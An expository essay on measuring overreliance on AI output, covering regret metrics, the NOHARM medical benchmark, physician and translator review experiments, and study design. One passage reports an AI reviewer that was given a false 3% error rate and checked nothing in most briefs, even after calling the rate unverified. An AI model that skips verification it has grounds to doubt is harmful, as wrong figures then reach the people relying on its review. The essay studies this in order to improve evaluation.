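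Biswas therefore prefers to measure regret, meaning how much worse a choice was, on average, than the best choice available at the time. The two measures ranked the simulated groups in opposite orders on hard tasks:

| AI on hard tasks | Severity-weighted overreliance | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 0.280 | 0.167 |
| High quality | 0.119 | 0.441 |

In the simulation, people with the weaker AI accepted more bad answers but lost less by accepting them, because they would also have done badly alone. People with the better AI deferred to it too often. The sizes of these effects come from the simulation's settings and are no guide to real offices, but the distinction between harm and overreliance holds anywhere. A severity-weighted total measures how much harm got through, while overreliance also requires that the reviewer had a better option.

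A reviewer can choose badly by believing that the AI is more accurate than it is. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who thinks the AI errs a tenth as often as it really does saves about 12 minutes per task but leaves ten times as many errors. Once those errors are counted, the net loss is 33.5 minutes. Overestimating the error rate tenfold leads to a loss of only about 7 minutes. Both figures assume that errors are common enough for the reviewer to check at least a little under either belief.

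Lijo tried this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs containing nine figures each. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as ten hours, so looking up all nine figures saved time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong. The actual rate was 30%. When Lijo told the reviewer this rate, no errors got through. When Lijo gave the rate as 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs kept a wrong figure.

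The reviewer's decision to check nothing was reasonable given the information it had, since 3% is below 4.5%. The harm arose because the error rate it was given was false. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 briefs, the reviewer called the rate unverified and then checked nothing. The reviewer was one AI model following the prices in its instructions, so this is not direct evidence about people. But it suggests that a study should record what its reviewers believed about the AI as well as what they missed.

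### Objections to tolerating small errors

A misspelling may be a sign of a more serious error, in which case a reviewer who ignores it misses a warning. Suppose 2% of drafts contain a harmful error, and misspellings appear in 60% of those drafts and 20% of the rest. A draft with a misspelling then has a 5.8% chance of containing a harmful error, compared with 1% for a draft without one.

A misspelling can be a warning of harmful errors elsewhere in a draft, which is a good reason to look harder for them. It doesn't justify giving the misspelling more points, because any harmful error is already scored separately. Correcting only the misspelling could make matters worse, since the next reader would lose the warning. The warning may be weaker in AI drafts than in human ones if the AI writes wrong doses and right ones in equally clean prose.

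Small errors can also reduce trust. A patient whose name is misspelt in a letter may doubt the advice in it, and a clinic may stop using AI drafts that were mostly sound, which would be underreliance. Raters should include these consequences in the grade, so the same slip might be graded functional in a letter to a patient and cosmetic in an internal log. A plain count treats every small error as if it reduced trust, when only some do. Still, the effect on trust is hard to capture with a fixed number of points per error, because readers may overlook one typing mistake but conclude from twenty that nobody read the document.

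The habit of accepting answers unchecked is a more awkward problem. In Biswas's model, people learn whether an AI's answers are right only by checking them, and those who use the AI without checking come to overestimate its accuracy. So even a reviewer who had good reason to stop checking no longer collects the evidence that justified it. Gathering that evidence also takes a lot of checking. By Lijo's calculation, a reviewer would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors in any of them to show with 95% confidence that an AI's error rate is below 0.85%.

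Lower stakes require fewer checked outputs before skipping the check is justified. In Lijo's experiment, Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote 140 briefs without making an error of its own. That puts its error rate below about 2.1%, which is less than the 4.5% at which a full check became worthwhile. Skipping the check was therefore defensible, but only for briefs of that kind, and only because somebody had checked the first 140. Occasional random checks would show whether it was still defensible.

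### How NOHARM grades medical advice

NOHARM, a benchmark of harm from AI medical advice, applies severity weights on a large scale. Its developers started with questions that primary-care physicians had written to specialists at Stanford Health Care. They altered details to protect the patients' identities and kept 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties. They then added ten variants of each case, for a total of 1,100 tasks.

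For each case, the developers collected actions that a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a blood test, starting a drug or referring the patient. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each of the 4,249 actions from 1 to 9. The rating determines both whether an AI should recommend the action and how bad it would be to get that wrong:

| Rating | What counts as an error | Severity | Weight |
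|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Leaving the action out | Severe | 24 |
| 8 | Leaving it out | Moderate | 8 |
| 7 | Leaving it out | Mild | 1 |
| 4 to 6 | Neither, because the action is debatable | None | One-third |
| 3 | Recommending the action | Mild | 1 |
| 2 | Recommending it | Moderate | 8 |
| 1 | Recommending it | Severe | 24 |

An error counts as severe only if all three raters called it severe. Otherwise it drops one level. The developers report that the raters' scores were within a three-point range for 95.5% of the clearly appropriate or inappropriate actions. But that range can include scores of 7, 8 and 9, which stand for mild, moderate and severe harm. The figure is therefore good evidence that the raters agreed on what a doctor should do, but much weaker evidence that they agreed on how severe the errors were.

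The overall score is the harmonic mean of weighted precision and weighted recall. Precision is the share of the AI's recommendations that were appropriate, and recall is the share of appropriate actions that the AI recommended. Suppose a case has four appropriate actions with weights of 24, 8, 1 and 1, and the AI recommends all but the first and adds nothing inappropriate. Its precision is 100%. Its recall is 75% by a plain count but 10/34 = 29% with the weights. Weighting therefore lowers the overall score from 86% to 45%.

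A language model matches each answer against the list of actions, and a second model reviews the matches. On 1,410 labels, the automated grader agreed with three physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, with a weighted kappa of 0.80 compared with 0.78 among the physicians. Those labels record whether an answer included an action, not how severe an error was, which the physicians had already settled. The grader was also strict, often counting an action as omitted when the answer only implied it.

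Across 20 language models and four specialised medical tools, following the advice could cause severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. A hypothetical adviser who recommended nothing had more potential for harm than any of the models, so rejecting everything an AI suggests isn't the safe option.

### Physicians who left out good advice

NOHARM's developers also ran a randomised experiment with 101 US physicians in general practice specialties. Each wrote management plans for six cases: two using ordinary references and internet searches without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The order varied between physicians. The automated grader scored all 606 plans the same way it scored the AI's answers.

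AI help raised the physicians' severity-weighted scores, but they still scored lower than many AI systems working alone. The transcripts suggest that this was partly because the physicians often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. If they had added every action it suggested, including any poor ones, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and GPT-5.4 as they had used it. Many physicians hardly consulted it, and those who did sent an average of 1.8 messages per case.

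The loss the experiment measured was therefore largely due to underreliance. A study of uncorrected errors would have counted the AI's mistakes that physicians copied and missed the good advice they ignored. But the comparison of suggestions counts only appropriate actions that either the physician or the AI proposed and the other didn't, so it doesn't show how often physicians copied harmful advice.

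Some of the apparent underreliance may have been sensible. Many of the omissions involved counselling or follow-up, which a physician might not consider part of the task, and the grader's strictness would have added others. Reading and recording every suggestion takes time, which is easier to justify for an action weighted 24 than for one weighted 1. A breakdown of the ignored suggestions by severity would show how many were worth that time.

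All of these results are scores against a list of recommended actions. No patient received treatment based on the plans, and the developers caution against reading the scores as rates of real clinical events. The cases were also mostly low-urgency outpatient puzzles. Because the main result was a weighted score, it doesn't by itself show whether counting all errors equally would have led to a different conclusion.

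### Drafts that clinicians used and discarded

In ordinary practice, the AI drafts that clinicians use can also be compared with those they discard. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, studied AI-drafted replies to patients' messages at Stanford Health Care. A language model checked 1,570 drafts for errors, using up to five similar past exchanges as a guide to how clinicians usually reply.

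| | Used drafts | Discarded drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of drafts | 132 | 1,438 |
| Detected errors | 36 | 989 |
| Errors per draft | 0.27 | 0.69 |

Clinicians were apparently good at avoiding drafts with obvious flaws. Incomplete answers were 8.0 percentage points less common in the drafts they used, and data from the wrong patient's chart was 2.4 points less common. But a few subtle clinical errors were slightly more common in used drafts: failures to escalate care (by 1.1 points), departures from clinical guidelines (0.9), missing advice on when to seek help (0.4), and failures to mention other possible diagnoses (0.3).

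If these percentages are shares of drafts, used drafts averaged 0.027 more errors of the four subtle kinds combined and about 0.44 fewer errors of all other kinds. Severity weights would therefore make used drafts look worse only if each subtle error counted more than 16 times as much as any other error. NOHARM's weight of 24 for a severe error is above that threshold, but its weight of 8 for a moderate error is not. However, acting on another patient's data is an obvious error that is also dangerous. If errors of that kind get the same high weight as the subtle ones, the break-even weight rises to roughly 140, and used drafts look better on any ordinary scale.

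The data don't support a much stronger conclusion. With 132 drafts, a difference of 1.1 percentage points is one or two messages. A physician who reviewed 100 of the drafts confirmed only 44% of the errors the software had labelled, and the software had caught only 58% of the errors the physician found. The software was weakest on clinical reasoning, where severity matters most. It flagged clinical reasoning problems in 36 drafts, while the physician flagged them in 54. It flagged communication problems in 32 drafts, compared with the physician's 16.

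These errors were also in the drafts, and the clinicians may have corrected some before sending their replies. The 36 errors are therefore not a count of residual errors and can't be used to calculate a miss rate. Taylor and colleagues' severity ratings from UC Davis have the same limitation.

The discarded drafts may hold evidence of underreliance. The software found errors in only 307 of the 1,570 drafts, so at least 1,131 of the discarded ones had no detected error. Some of these surely had errors that the software missed, and a clinician may reasonably discard a correct draft that is too long or sounds cold. But some were probably good enough to use, and a study that examines only the errors in accepted drafts would not count them.

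### Planted errors of known severity

Biro and colleagues' 2025 experiment comes closer to measuring what reviewers miss, because the researchers knew where the errors were. According to a summary in PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary-care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. At least 13 physicians missed each one, and only one physician corrected all four. The trade magazine Medical Economics lists the errors, which might be graded as follows:

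| Error in the draft | Possible grade | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Typing error in a drug's name | Cosmetic, if the drug is still recognisable | 1 |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | Functional | 5 |
| Missed signs of a blood clot | Harmful | 25 |
| Missed signs of ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in a child | Harmful | 25 |

Weighting can change a single physician's miss rate a great deal. A physician who missed two of the four errors has a plain miss rate of 50%, but a weighted rate of 11% (6/56) if the misses were the first two errors and 89% (50/56) if they were the last two.

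Severity weights make almost no difference to the miss rate of the physicians as a group. The physicians missed 66.6% of the erroneous drafts on average, and at least 65% of them missed each one, so no more than about 71% can have missed any one draft. The group's weighted miss rate must therefore lie between 65% and about 71% whatever the weights, which means the group missed most of the errors under any severity grading.

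The severity of an error affects whether missing it was reasonable. Two of the 18 drafts, or 11%, failed to recognise a condition that can kill. At that rate, checking for such errors is well worth the time. The physicians' opinions also suggest misplaced trust more than a calculated decision to save time, since 90% called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use. Still, no real patient was waiting for a reply, so the physicians had less reason to check than they would in a clinic.

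AI drafts can be dangerous even when no one has planted errors in them. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes an oncology study in which about 7% of GPT-4's replies to invented messages posed a risk of severe harm or death. Newer models may do better, but the rate would have to fall a long way before it made sense to skip the check.

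Separating errors by severity did change what researchers could see in one translation study, *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 24 professional translators corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch, some with possible errors highlighted and some without. The researchers also planted 13 critical errors, such as reversed numbers and negated statements.

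Overall quality scores did not differ markedly between translators with and without highlights, but those with highlights edited 16% to 20% more of the critical errors. Most of them said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, so anyone relying on the overall scores or the translators' own impressions would have missed the gain. With 13 errors and only three translators per type of highlighting in each language, the gain amounts to a handful of corrections, and the study needs to be repeated on a larger scale.

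### What a fair test needs

A test of overreliance has to start from the severity profile of the AI draft, because a reviewer can only miss errors that were there. It also has to separate the errors that survived review from those the reviewer added, and compare the result with the same work done without AI. The invented figures below, per 100 notes, show why each step matters.

| | Cosmetic | Functional | Harmful | All errors | Points (weights 1, 5, 25) |
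|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the AI drafts | 150 | 30 | 4 | 184 | 400 |
| Survived review | 80 | 6 | 1 | 87 | 135 |
| Added by reviewers | 10 | 2 | 1 | 13 | 45 |
| In the accepted notes | 90 | 8 | 2 | 100 | 180 |
| In notes written without AI | 60 | 12 | 3 | 75 | 195 |

The reviewers missed 87 of the 184 errors in the drafts (47%), which carried 34% of the severity points. They missed one of the four harmful errors and introduced another. A researcher who compared only the totals in the drafts and the accepted notes would see harmful errors fall from four to two and wrongly conclude that reviewers had missed half of them. The errors that reviewers introduced account for a quarter of the points in the accepted notes, and it would be wrong to attribute those errors to reliance on the AI unless the draft had prompted them.

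Notes written without the AI have errors too, so a miss rate of 47% is not enough reason to withdraw it. How the two sets of notes compare depends on the weights. The AI-assisted notes have 30 more cosmetic errors, four fewer functional ones and one fewer harmful one, which gives them more errors in total but slightly fewer points. They score better whenever four functional errors and one harmful error together outweigh 30 cosmetic ones. The difference of one harmful error could easily be chance, so a real study would need far more than 100 notes.

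Lijo recommends that auditors examine the finished work from both groups without knowing which used AI, and that researchers report time alongside errors. If AI saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per 100 tasks, it saves time overall as long as an error takes less than 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes to correct. Lijo applies this to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who chose a consulting task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI were right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes. Those given GPT-4 and some training in it were right 60.0% of the time and took 26.2 minutes. GPT-4 therefore saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct. When errors differ in severity, a single break-even time is not enough, and researchers should compare the time saved with the change in errors at each severity level.

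None of the studies of human reviewers described so far meets all of these requirements. The NOHARM experiment included a comparison without AI, but the physicians wrote their own plans instead of correcting a draft. Sarti and colleagues graded both the machine translations and the corrected versions, but did not have anyone translate the same texts from scratch. Chen and colleagues had both the drafts and the final replies, but counted errors only in the drafts.

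Even a study with all three parts would measure only how much harm reliance on AI caused or prevented. To show that reviewers relied on it too much, researchers would also need to know how long the checks took and what reviewers believed about the AI's error rate. They could tell some reviewers the true rate, or vary the stakes. If reviewers who know the rate check more and leave fewer harmful errors, the others were probably trusting the AI too much. If knowing the rate changes nothing, the checks may have taken too much time or effort, or the errors may have been too hard to see. Researchers should also count the correct AI content that reviewers deleted or ignored, graded on the same scale, so that a reviewer who rejects everything doesn't get a perfect score.
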